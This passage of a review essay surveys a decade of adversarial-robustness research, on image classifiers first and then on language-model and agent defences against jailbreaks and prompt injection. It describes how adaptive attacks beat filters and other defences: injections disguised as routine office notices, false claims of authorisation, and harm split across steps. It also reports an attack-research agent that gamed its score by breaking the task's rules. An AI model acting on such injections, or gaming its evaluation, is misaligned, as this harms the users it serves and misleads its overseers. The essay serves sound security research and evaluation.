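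Such close agreement is rare outside simple tasks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that a common type of certified defence typically covers only changes too small for people to notice, and takes a lot of computation. Most published defences have no useful lower bound on robust accuracy.

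## How much has a decade of papers improved the robustness of image classifiers?

Few defences for image classifiers have withstood attacks tailored to them. The most successful is adversarial training, and almost all the measured progress since 2018 builds on it. On the most popular benchmark, the best robust accuracy rose from 44% in 2018 to 74% in 2024, but researchers disagree about how much this improvement matters.

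### Adversarial training

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Madry and colleagues described adversarial training as two nested problems:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ], where δ changes no pixel by more than ε.

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ that increases the loss most. In the outer problem, the designer looks for parameters θ that minimise the average of this worst-case loss. Ordinary training is the same problem with δ fixed at zero.

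In practice, the training software runs PGD for about ten steps against the current network, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked images. The adjusted network has different weaknesses, so the next batch of images needs new attacks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that each training step therefore takes nine times as much computation.

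A simple linear classifier shows how adversarial training changes what a model learns. Suppose that on a typical image, one strong feature adds 0.3 to the score of the right class and ten faint features add 0.05 each, for a total of 0.8. If every feature has a weight of 1 and the attacker can change each by 0.1, the attacker can lower the score by 1.1, to −0.3, which makes the classification wrong. If the classifier uses only the strong feature, the score starts at 0.3 and the attacker can lower it only to 0.2. Adversarial training therefore pushes the model to ignore the faint features, because the attacker can subtract twice as much through each one as it adds to the score. But the faint features carry information, so a model that ignores them will make more mistakes on ordinary images where the strong feature is unclear.

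Unlike most other defences, adversarial training removes some adversarial examples instead of only making them harder to find. It also leaves the gradients usable, so outsiders can test it with standard attacks. It still needs a strong attack during training. Madry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points and found that the runs ended at similar losses. This suggested, but did not prove, that no nearby perturbation was much worse than the ones PGD found.

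### The record on RobustBench

*RobustBench* is a public ranking that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues created to track real progress. They generally accept only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and do not run an optimisation on each input, because defences that break these rules often only mask gradients. They test every entry with AutoAttack, and anyone who finds a stronger attack on a model can submit the lower score.

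The main ranking uses CIFAR-10 and lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. The table shows the main improvements in the record by year of publication. The network column gives the number of layers and the relative width of a WideResNet, a common design for image classifiers.

| Year | Main change | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
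| 2018 | Adversarial training with PGD | 34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | New loss function (TRADES) | 34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra images and a much larger network | 70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | New ways of varying the training images | 70-16 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
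| 2023 | Modified network design | 70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a larger network | 94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Better training methods account for roughly half of the rise. Without added images, the best RobustBench score for the network that Madry and colleagues used rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 58.04% in 2022, and no later entry with that network and data has beaten it. The largest gain came with TRADES, a loss function with one term for accuracy on the unaltered image and another for how much the output changes under attack. However, the loss function may account for less of the gain than the table suggests, because in 2020 Rice, Wong and Kolter reported that stopping ordinary adversarial training early, before the network overfits, could match most of the newer methods. Their model scored 53.42%, though on a wider network.

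Data and network size account for most of the rest, and they work best together. The 2020 paper *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* has several entries that separate their effects. Extra images raised the score of its largest network from 57.14% to 65.87%. Moving up to that network from one with about half as many layers gained only 0.3 points without extra images, while moving up to it from a smaller network gained 3.1 points with them.

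CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers used image generators to make more. The quality of the generator seems to matter more than the number of images. In 2021, a network trained with 100 million synthetic images scored 66.10%. In 2023, a network of the same size scored 70.69% with half as many images from a better generator.

Progress has slowed sharply. The record rose by 22 points between the 2018 paper and October 2020, but by only 8 in the nearly four years that followed. The 2024 entry still led the ranking in April 2026. When *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed RobustBench in July, the newest CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench also dated from 2024.

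Three other entries looked like records until someone attacked them more carefully. Each one added a component to an existing model.

| Added component | Original model | With component, under AutoAttack | With component, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block (2021) | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on the modified 70-16 network (2024) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
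| MeanSparse on the 94-16 network (2024) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's internal signals. Attackers bypassed it with BPDA, the 2018 method that uses a stand-in when computing gradients. In all three cases, the extra component left the model slightly less robust than before. Bunzel still lists the last of them as the most robust model, at 75.28%. The benchmark also worked as intended, since it now shows the corrected scores beside the original ones.

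### The limits of scale

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. In the case of perfectly realistic synthetic images, their main formula is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

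where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large they become.

The formula showed that the 2023 record holder was too large for the amount of data used to train it. With the same training budget, a network with 79 million parameters scored 71.59%, about one percentage point higher than the record holder, which had 267 million. A larger budget then produced the 73.71% record.

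Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. They estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used to set the record. Extrapolating this far is very uncertain, and the forecast assumes the same kind of network and training method. A better method could change how accuracy grows with computation, as several did between 2018 and 2022.

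They also looked at the 2,629 test images on which their best model failed under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions. The people's accuracy was on average 25 percentage points lower than on the originals. If they had classified all the other test images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

Some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. The team judged 727 of them invalid, meaning that fewer than two of the four raters got the label right and no person did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had created a recognisable object of the wrong class, which fooled most of the people as well as the model. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. These exact figures are weakly supported because they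 rely on three raters from the team that built the model. But anyone can look at the images, which show that altering such small pictures by 8/255 is sometimes enough to change the right answer.

Later work has not easily overcome these limits. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, a tenfold increase in data reduced the attack success rate by 3.2%, and a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully chosen images did better than others trained on far more. The attacks used random noise, masks and style changes, with no gradient search, so the results are limited evidence of how the models would perform against a determined attacker.

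Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric explanation for the difficulty. They generated images that a network assigns to a class such as "cat" with over 90% confidence, and estimated how many independent directions those images vary in. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the images can vary in at most 3,072 directions. Real photographs of one class vary in about 10 directions by this measure, but the images an ordinary network confidently classifies as cats vary in about 3,060, and most look like random noise to a person. Because these images vary in almost every possible direction, a photograph of a dog is never far from an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

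Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had fewer such directions, but even the best had about 250. For a few classes, the most robust networks produced recognisable animals. The correlation does not show that reducing the number of directions would make a network robust. The 90% threshold may also exaggerate the difference, because robust networks usually classify real photographs with only 60% to 70% confidence.

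### Randomised smoothing

A certified defence comes with a proof that holds even if someone finds a better attack. RobustBench includes one such model, with a proof for changes of up to 8/255. The proof covers 32.24% of the test images, and AutoAttack fails on 32.64%, so a better attack could succeed on at most another 0.4% of the test images. But the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. RobustBench mostly ranks models without proofs, so newer certified models may do better.

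Proofs of that kind are hard to obtain for large networks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described a method that works with any classifier. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the top class has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the answer cannot change as long as the attacker moves the image by less than

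R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

R is a straight-line distance between images. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. Suppose the noise is 0.5, the top class has a probability of 0.99, and the runner-up has the remaining 0.01. Then R = 0.25 × 4.65, which is about 1.16.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of answers each class receives cannot change much. The worst case is a classifier whose boundary is flat and perpendicular to the attacker's change. Even then, the top class keeps at least 91% of the answers after a change of 0.5 and 63% after a change of 1.0. The runner-up does not tie with it until the change reaches 1.16.

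Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a deep network. Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies per image and used a cautious lower bound, so each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p₁.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images against changes of up to 0.5. In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini said that certified robustness on ImageNet was the result that had surprised him most. Later that year, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, raised the figure to 71% by using a ready-made diffusion model to remove the noise before classification.

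Certified models for CIFAR-10 are still much less accurate than adversarially trained ones. *LipShiFT* (2025) describes networks whose output cannot change quickly as the input changes, which makes their robustness easier to prove. They classified 72% to 74% of unaltered images correctly, and 65% to 67% under AutoAttack with changes of up to 36/255, or about 0.14. Some other certified designs do better. But the best adversarially trained network that Croce and colleagues list for this kind of change scores 95.54% on unaltered images and 84.97% under AutoAttack with changes of up to 0.5.

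### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate, like the seven-word guarantee for the spam filter, holds against every attack within its limit, however much the attacker knows. It is the only kind of claim in an attack-defence cycle that a later paper cannot overturn, unless the proof or the software contains a mistake.

The limit can be tight, though. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74, so a radius of 1.16 does not cover every change the main benchmark allows. Brightening the whole picture by 5% of the range, which a person might barely notice, moves it 2.8. The model may still give the right answer, but the certificate no longer guarantees it. The proof also does not cover an attacker who can rotate the picture, crop it or choose a different one.

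A certificate guarantees only that a model's answer stays the same, which is a problem if the correct answer changes. Some of the attacked images Bartoldson and colleagues studied had come to look like a different animal. A model certified against those changes would be guaranteed to keep giving the old label.

### Costs and side effects

Papers on robust models usually omit the accuracy of an equivalent ordinary model, so Bunzel calculated the difference in accuracy for 186 models on RobustBench. On CIFAR-10 with the usual limit, robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, it was 17.5 points, or 14.0 when Bunzel compared only models of the same design.

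Robust models have lost less accuracy on unaltered images as they have improved. The 2024 record holder classifies 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 94.78% for the ordinary network that RobustBench uses for comparison. By Raff and colleagues' method, the robust model would make fewer mistakes overall than the ordinary one once attacks made up about 1.5% of inputs. The threshold was 17.5% for the older robust classifier that Eykholt and colleagues tested. The best ordinary model Bunzel found scores 99.50%, and comparing the 2024 robust model with that one raises the threshold to about 7%, if attacks always fool the ordinary model. These figures ignore the cost of training and assume that attackers stay within 8/255.

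Gains have been smaller on harder tasks. Croce and colleagues list a best robust accuracy of 42.66% on CIFAR-100 at the same limit, and 59.68% on ImageNet when the attacker may change each pixel by only 4/255.

Robustness to small changes does not reliably carry over to other kinds of change. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained models got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog may be an unusually bad case, because adversarial training helps on average across the full set of CIFAR-10 corruptions, which also includes noise and blur. One adversarially trained network scored 82.82% on that set, compared with 73.46% for the ordinary model, but methods designed for such corruptions reached 92.78%.

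*Auto-ART* found a similar problem with deliberate attacks. When it tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 ranking using other measures of the size of a change, it found failures that the per-pixel test had missed.

### Is this good progress?

The case for the benchmark is that it let researchers build on one another's work. For the 2024 record holder, Bartoldson and colleagues combined the 2019 loss function, a standard network design and the 2023 recipe for synthetic data, and mainly improved the proportions. They could do this because the earlier models had all been evaluated with the same test. The ranking also filtered out components that only appeared to help, such as MeanSparse.

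Carlini gives a much bleaker account in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020). He had expected the answer to be "undeniably", but the thirteen defences that he and Tramèr's team had just broken failed for much the same reasons as earlier ones, and he saw no new lesson in the failures.

He blamed the way conferences select papers. Each major conference received 50 to 100 papers on defences and had too few expert reviewers to check them. Designers who broke their own defence had nothing to publish. Reviewers also tended to reject modest claims about a restricted attacker, which encouraged sweeping claims that turned out to be false.

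By 2022 he was comparing the field with others that had moved faster. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, he pointed out that image generators had progressed in eight years from crude pictures to a convincing picture of a corgi on a bicycle in Times Square, and that cryptographers had taken less than six years to produce AES, an almost perfect cipher. Undergraduates, however, could still break newly published defences against adversarial examples. Like Gilmer and colleagues, he asked who the adversary in these papers was supposed to be.

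The comparison with AES is a little unfair, because cryptographers can design a cipher however they like and state exactly what it must do. A classifier has to agree with human judgement about what a picture shows, which nobody has managed to define. The comparison with image generation is also incomplete, because better generators have helped to improve robustness. They supplied the synthetic images behind the latest robustness records, and a diffusion model produced the large improvement in certified accuracy on ImageNet. This supports Carlini's view in one respect, since some of the recent progress came from outside the field.

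Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Carlini looks at newly published defences, most of which fail, while the RobustBench record tracks the best surviving model, which can improve even when the typical paper contributes nothing. In a 2019 talk, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini proposed a third measure, how much researchers learn. By that standard he credited the field with discoveries such as gradient masking, and he later said that it had become very good at testing defences when people tried hard.

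*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Carlini co-wrote, brings the two positions closer together. It calls robustness to small changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved, but recommends studying such narrow problems because researchers can define them precisely and compare results. It also asks authors to say whether they aim to improve real security or scientific understanding. On this view, the benchmark was a reasonable scientific project, but it was a mistake to present its results as protection against real attackers.

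The higher scores would help less in practice against an attacker who gets more chances. For an attacker who knows the model fully and must alter one randomly chosen image within the limit, the probability of causing a wrong answer fell from 56% in 2018 to 26% in 2024. If the attacker can choose among ten random images, the probability that at least one will work fell only from almost 100% to 95%.

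## Have defences for language models fared better?

Designers of defences for language models lack the precisely stated problem that researchers had when they slowly made image classifiers more robust. Rando and colleagues argue that the field has moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warn that another decade of work may produce little progress.

### No fixed limit and no clear score

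A program can easily count a classifier's mislabelled images, but successful jailbreaks are harder to count because they depend on whether the model's answer is harmful, and harm has no formal definition. Early papers searched the answer for set phrases. Most researchers now have a second language model judge the answer, but many of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack can also fool the judge along with the model, so that the experimenter records the attack as a failure. A designer can also build the test's own judge into the defence and block whatever it flags. That defence would get a perfect score while doing nothing about the attacks the judge misses.

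Designers must also show that the defended model is still useful, since a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. For an image classifier, accuracy on unaltered images is enough to show this, but no single test covers the open-ended range of tasks people use chatbots for.

Researchers limited how much an attacker could change an image because the correct label had to stay the same. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, "dog" is the right answer. But a chatbot should refuse to explain how to build a bomb no matter what the user types, so researchers let the attacker type anything. Attackers have given the model a character to play, spread a request over a long conversation, and added strings of gibberish. Those who have the model's parameters can also retrain it. Different laboratories therefore have no equivalent of ε to agree on, and a certificate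 would have no stated limit within which to guarantee robustness.

Text also makes the search for attacks harder. Words cannot be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so gradient attacks on language models use the gradient only to suggest replacement tokens (words or parts of words), which they then have to test. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared the best-known gradient attack, GCG, with a method in which one language model writes and refines attacks on another. On a small open model, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time and the model-written attacks 45.2%, although GCG had full access to the model and the other method used only its responses. Black-box attacks commonly beat white-box ones on language models, whereas on image classifiers such a result is a sign of a faulty test.

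Results from commercial products are also hard to check, because companies update the products without announcement and often patch them against newly published attacks. The patches help users, but a researcher who repeats an experiment later cannot tell which version they are testing.

Prompt injection against an agent is easier to score than a jailbreak. AgentDojo, one of the test suites that Siu and colleagues examined, puts an agent in a simulated workplace, bank, travel service or chat system. A program checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email or moving money. But the attacker can still write anything, and a designer can test too few attacks.

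### Twelve defences, one attack loop

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Designers of image defences had learned to try adaptive attacks on their own work. Most designers of language model defences instead relied on static evaluation, testing a defence on a fixed set of attacks made before it existed. Others ran a general-purpose attack on a small budget without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider these practices worse than those of image research a decade earlier.

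All their attacks repeat four steps:

1. Propose candidate inputs.
2. Score them by how the defended system responds.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Use the results to update the way new candidates are proposed.

PGD follows the same pattern and uses the gradient to generate each candidate change. For language models, Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one defence, because GCG is slow and unreliable. GCG normally takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, about 256,000 queries in total, to find a string of 20 tokens.

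Their second method was reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model by rewarding success. The model made five attempts per session and saw the system's response and a score after each. After 32 sessions, training adjusted the model's parameters to favour what had worked. The third method was a search that kept a pool of past attempts and used a language model to rewrite them. Another model scored each result from 1 to 10 so that the search could build on near misses, which a record of only success or failure would not identify. The search could make up to 800 queries per case. The fourth method was a contest for human attackers.

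### Why each kind of defence failed

Some defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's standard hand-written attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Both defences emphasise the user's task, and attacks often got around them by presenting the attacker's task as a step that had to come first. RPO adds a prompt optimised against earlier jailbreaks, and reinforcement learning got past it 98% of the time.

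Spotlighting contributed little even to the 1% figure, which came from tests on Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injection. Without Spotlighting, the standard attack succeeded against that model only 5% of the time. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without.

Meta-SecAlign, Circuit Breakers and StruQ form a second group of defences, which train the model on examples of attacks. Meta-SecAlign's designers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, and the search raised this to 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, often by imitating instructions from the system's operator. Nasr and colleagues attribute these failures to training on attacks that were weak or prepared in advance. Adversarial training for image classifiers works better because it generates new attacks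 against the current network at every step. Doing the same for a language model would take a lot of computation, since even a successful search usually takes many queries to the model.

A third group of defences uses a separate filter to detect attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested four. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and the fourth is Google's Model Armor. The standard attack never got past PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the search did so 71% of the time. The search got past the other three at least 90% of the time. The attacker looked for an input that got past both the model and the detector, as Carlini and Wagner did when they broke ten image detectors. Many successful injections read like routine office notices, such as a company rule that required deleting a file. A filter cannot distinguish an invented rule from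 a real one, so blocking every such notice would also block real ones.

The last two defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the system treats the text as an attack. Researchers used reinforcement learning to find text that still let the model repeat the secret word but redefined the terms of the user's task. A model asked whether a message was positive or negative would instead classify it as spam or not spam, with over 80% accuracy.

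MELON runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, the instructions probably came from the data. On Meta's Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, because some injections happened to work only in the first run. Given the full design, it produced injections that told the agent to ignore them when summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

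### A fairer comparison

Nasr and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the twelve defences, because they tested each one as its original paper did and used different attacks. But they ran the search against seven of them on the same 80 AgentDojo cases, leaving out a few for Protect AI. The table also shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed across the whole suite when not under attack.

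| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Standard attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
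| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The standard attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. Someone who tested a defence using only that attack and that model could have reported a 0% attack success rate even if the defence did nothing.

PIGuard did best on Gemini, but it roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting, PIGuard and Model Armor noticeably reduced the search's success rate. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search budget to overcome this, but they did not test it.

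They deliberately put no limit on the attacker's computing power, but on Gemini the median successful search needed between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence. A defender could more easily object to the feedback than to the unlimited computing power, because the search used the system's responses and, for the filters, the detector's confidence score, which an outsider might not get.

### People against the search

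More than 500 people entered the contest for human attackers, which offered $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. They wrote injections for AgentDojo agents and could watch each agent's reasoning and actions as it worked. Nobody told them which defences, if any, were in place. Each challenge had a prize for the shortest injection that worked, so people kept experimenting after their first success.

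At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that people and the search both attacked, while the search succeeded on 69%. However, this compares a crowd, often of several hundred people, with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, about two more cases than the search, and the search beat the other two. The contest therefore shows that a defence that survives one automated search may still be breakable, but it is much weaker evidence that a skilled person is better than a program.

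The contest is also a poor way to measure how much each defence helps. For one task on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard. The filter is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack. A more natural explanation is that different people tried each version, or that they practised on one before trying the other.

Researchers could rely on PGD to attack image classifiers because no person could match its results by hand. Testing a language model defence thoroughly still takes human effort. Nasr and colleagues advise designers to spend time attacking their own defence by hand and to make it easy for others to do the same.

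### Attackers with less feedback

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a weaker attacker, who does not know which defence is in place and learns only how many times an injection succeeded. The attacker uses a language model to study past attempts, guess why they failed, and write a new one, and gets six tries. Each injection also has to work for several user requests, because a real attacker rarely knows what the user will ask.

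On OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini, this attack raised the success rate from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard rose only to 4.6%. Published attack success rates against PIGuard therefore include 0%, 4.6%, 28% and 71%. These figures come from different models, task sets and attackers, and any of them could mislead someone who does not know the threat model.

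How well a defence works also depends heavily on what the user asks for. Ma and colleagues divided requests by how much they left to outside material. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" leaves nothing, while a request to do everything on an online to-do list lets anyone who can edit the list choose the agent's actions. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded on 17.3% of the first kind and 54.2% of the second. When the agent is already looking for things to do, an injection can pass as another item on the list and need not look like a command. Defences that restrict an agent's actions from outside the model mostly resisted attacks better, though some made the agent considerably less useful.

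Some models are also much harder to attack than others. The standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5. Hofer and colleagues found that their written attacks worked about 5% of the time on GPT-5, and that attacks developed on small open models did not transfer to it. Attackers can often defeat an image classifier by developing their attack on a substitute model, but this approach may be of little use against a leading language model.

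A defence that stops the standard attack in a static evaluation would probably also stop many of the crude instructions planted on the public web, and Nasr and colleagues think filters are worth using against unsophisticated attackers. But the result gives very little evidence about how the defence would handle attacks as carefully worded as the Copilot email.

### Testing since 2025

Some designers now test each defence against attacks tailored to it, although this is slow. *APEX (2026)*, which proposes a defence that checks an agent's actions, optimises three published adaptive attacks separately against every defence it compares.

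*RATION (2026)* controls what an agent may do according to the estimated risk. Its designers tested it against two attacks that could run the agent up to 200 times per task, then replayed the resulting attacks against rival defences without adapting them to those defences. They acknowledge that this may make the rivals look stronger than they are. Knowing how a defence works does not guarantee a strong attack. The designers used their knowledge of RATION to write one by hand, and it did worse than the test suite's ready-made attacks, which an automated process had already refined against another agent.

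Designers of defences still vary in how well they prepare for adaptive attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reviews defences for browser agents. One defence's designers had prepared it for adaptive text attacks, another's had tested a single fixed instruction aimed at their filter, and a third's had not considered tailored attacks. Defences against jailbreaks have the same weakness. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), two adaptive attacks defeated both of the fixed defences tested, including Meta's widely used filter Llama Guard 3.

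### Agents that break defences

Good adaptive attacks take expert time, and experts have little reason to spend it on a single defence. Carlini and colleagues point out in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers do not usually consider breaking one defence worth publishing. They tend to break eight to thirteen in a single paper. Many published defences may therefore never face a serious attack from anyone but their designers.

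AI agents could fill that gap, though those tested in *AutoAdvExBench* broke 87% of simplified image defences but only 37% of defences in real research code. The simplified ones came from a Google self-study course, which had rewritten published defences to make them easy to analyse. The lower success rate on real defences therefore probably has more to do with handling messy code than with knowing how to attack. Results from two models support this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the simplified defences (75% and 79%), but Sonnet broke 13% of the real ones and Opus 30%.

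Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models could have seen in training. But in an early version of the experiment, giving an agent the paper that described an attack did not help it much. A successful attack also does not always mean that the original defence is broken, because Carlini and colleagues may have run some defences in simplified form or with poor settings. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so today's agents would probably do better.

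*Claudini* gave agents a different job. They had to improve the gradient-based algorithms that search for attacks on language models, and did not write any attacks themselves. Each algorithm looks for a short string of tokens x that makes a model produce a chosen sequence t₁, t₂, … by minimising the loss

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | the input including x, and the earlier target tokens).

The loss reaches zero when the model is certain to produce the whole sequence. An agent received 33 published algorithms and their results, then repeatedly wrote a new version, ran it on a fixed computing budget and studied the outcome. In the main experiment, the agent used three small models and random target sequences, so it could not rely on the meaning of the text.

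The resulting algorithms also worked on Meta-SecAlign, which the agents had never used. The test was to make the model output a single word instead of following the user's instruction. The best new algorithms succeeded in all 50 cases, compared with 82% for the best older one after careful tuning. In a separate experiment, an agent developed attacks on an open model from OpenAI that filters harmful requests. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best algorithm got 80% past the filter, compared with 47.5% for the best older one.

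These attacks need the model's parameters, so they do not directly threaten products that keep them secret. Meta-SecAlign was insecure even before these attacks, since Nasr and colleagues had beaten it 96% of the time on AgentDojo with ordinary language.

### What recombination says about incremental papers

The agents in *Claudini* mostly combined parts of published algorithms and adjusted settings such as step sizes and the number of restarts. The best algorithm from Claude Opus 4.6 merged two variants of an existing method, and the agent then tried 46 versions that differed only in their settings. The agents' few new ideas were mainly ways for a search to escape when it got stuck.

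This casts doubt on many small improvements reported in the literature. Tuning alone reduced the average loss of the strongest published algorithm from 3.78 to 1.70. A new algorithm with a loss of 2.5 would look much better than the old one at its default settings, but worse than the tuned version. *Claudini* therefore recommends that anyone proposing a new attack compare it with tuned versions of earlier ones. Reports that a defence withstood a published attack are open to the same doubt, because the attack may have failed only for lack of tuning.

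The incremental papers were still useful to the agents. Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with the full library of published methods, compared with 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access. Small contributions can therefore be useful in later work, even when the improvement each one claimed came mostly from tuning. There is less reason to write another such paper now that an agent can test a hundred combinations by itself, but a paper that explains why a whole class of defences fails is harder to replace.

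Automated research also needs supervision. Late in one run, after an agent had stopped finding legitimate improvements, it began to game the score. It exceeded the permitted string length, tried many random starting points, and started each new attempt from the previous best answer. The score on the training case improved sharply, but the attacks did not work better on new cases.

### Recording why an attack works

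Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, tried to have agents produce explanations as well as attacks. Their system, AHA, must state why it expects a target to fail, and what evidence would prove it wrong, before it writes an attack. For example, it might propose that the target accepts a claim of ownership without checking it. If the target does check, the explanation is wrong. AHA keeps an explanation only after at least three confirmations, at least one of which must be a successful attack. It must also satisfy

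(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6.

Three confirmations in three tests give 0.8, which passes, whereas three in five give 0.57, which does not.

AHA collected 117 explanations, which Mao and colleagues sorted into eight families. The most common was a false claim of authorisation, which appeared in 15 of 18 experimental settings. Another was splitting harm across steps. In one case, six edits to a software project's configuration together removed its security scan, though none looked dangerous alone.

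They then tested whether the explanations helped with new cases. Each method got one attempt per case, without feedback. The table averages the success rates over two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex.

| Test suite | AHA | Best other automated method | The suite's published attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard (harmful requests over several messages) | 76.1% | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| AgentDyn (prompt injection) | 22.6% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
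| DTap (both kinds) | 42.2% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

Across all three suites, AHA averaged 47.0%, against 32.8% for the best other automated method. But the published attacks averaged 37.0% without any new search, and did slightly better than AHA on DTap. The rules also suited AHA, because the other methods normally improve an attack by trying it repeatedly.

AHA also used stronger models for its research. When Mao and colleagues gave it the same model as most of its rivals and tested it on one target model, it tied for first place on AgentHazard and led by only about one point on DTap. It kept a clear lead on AgentDyn, with 33.9% against 23.2%. The targets were Claude Code and Codex running Chinese models, so the results do not show how these products perform with their makers' own models.

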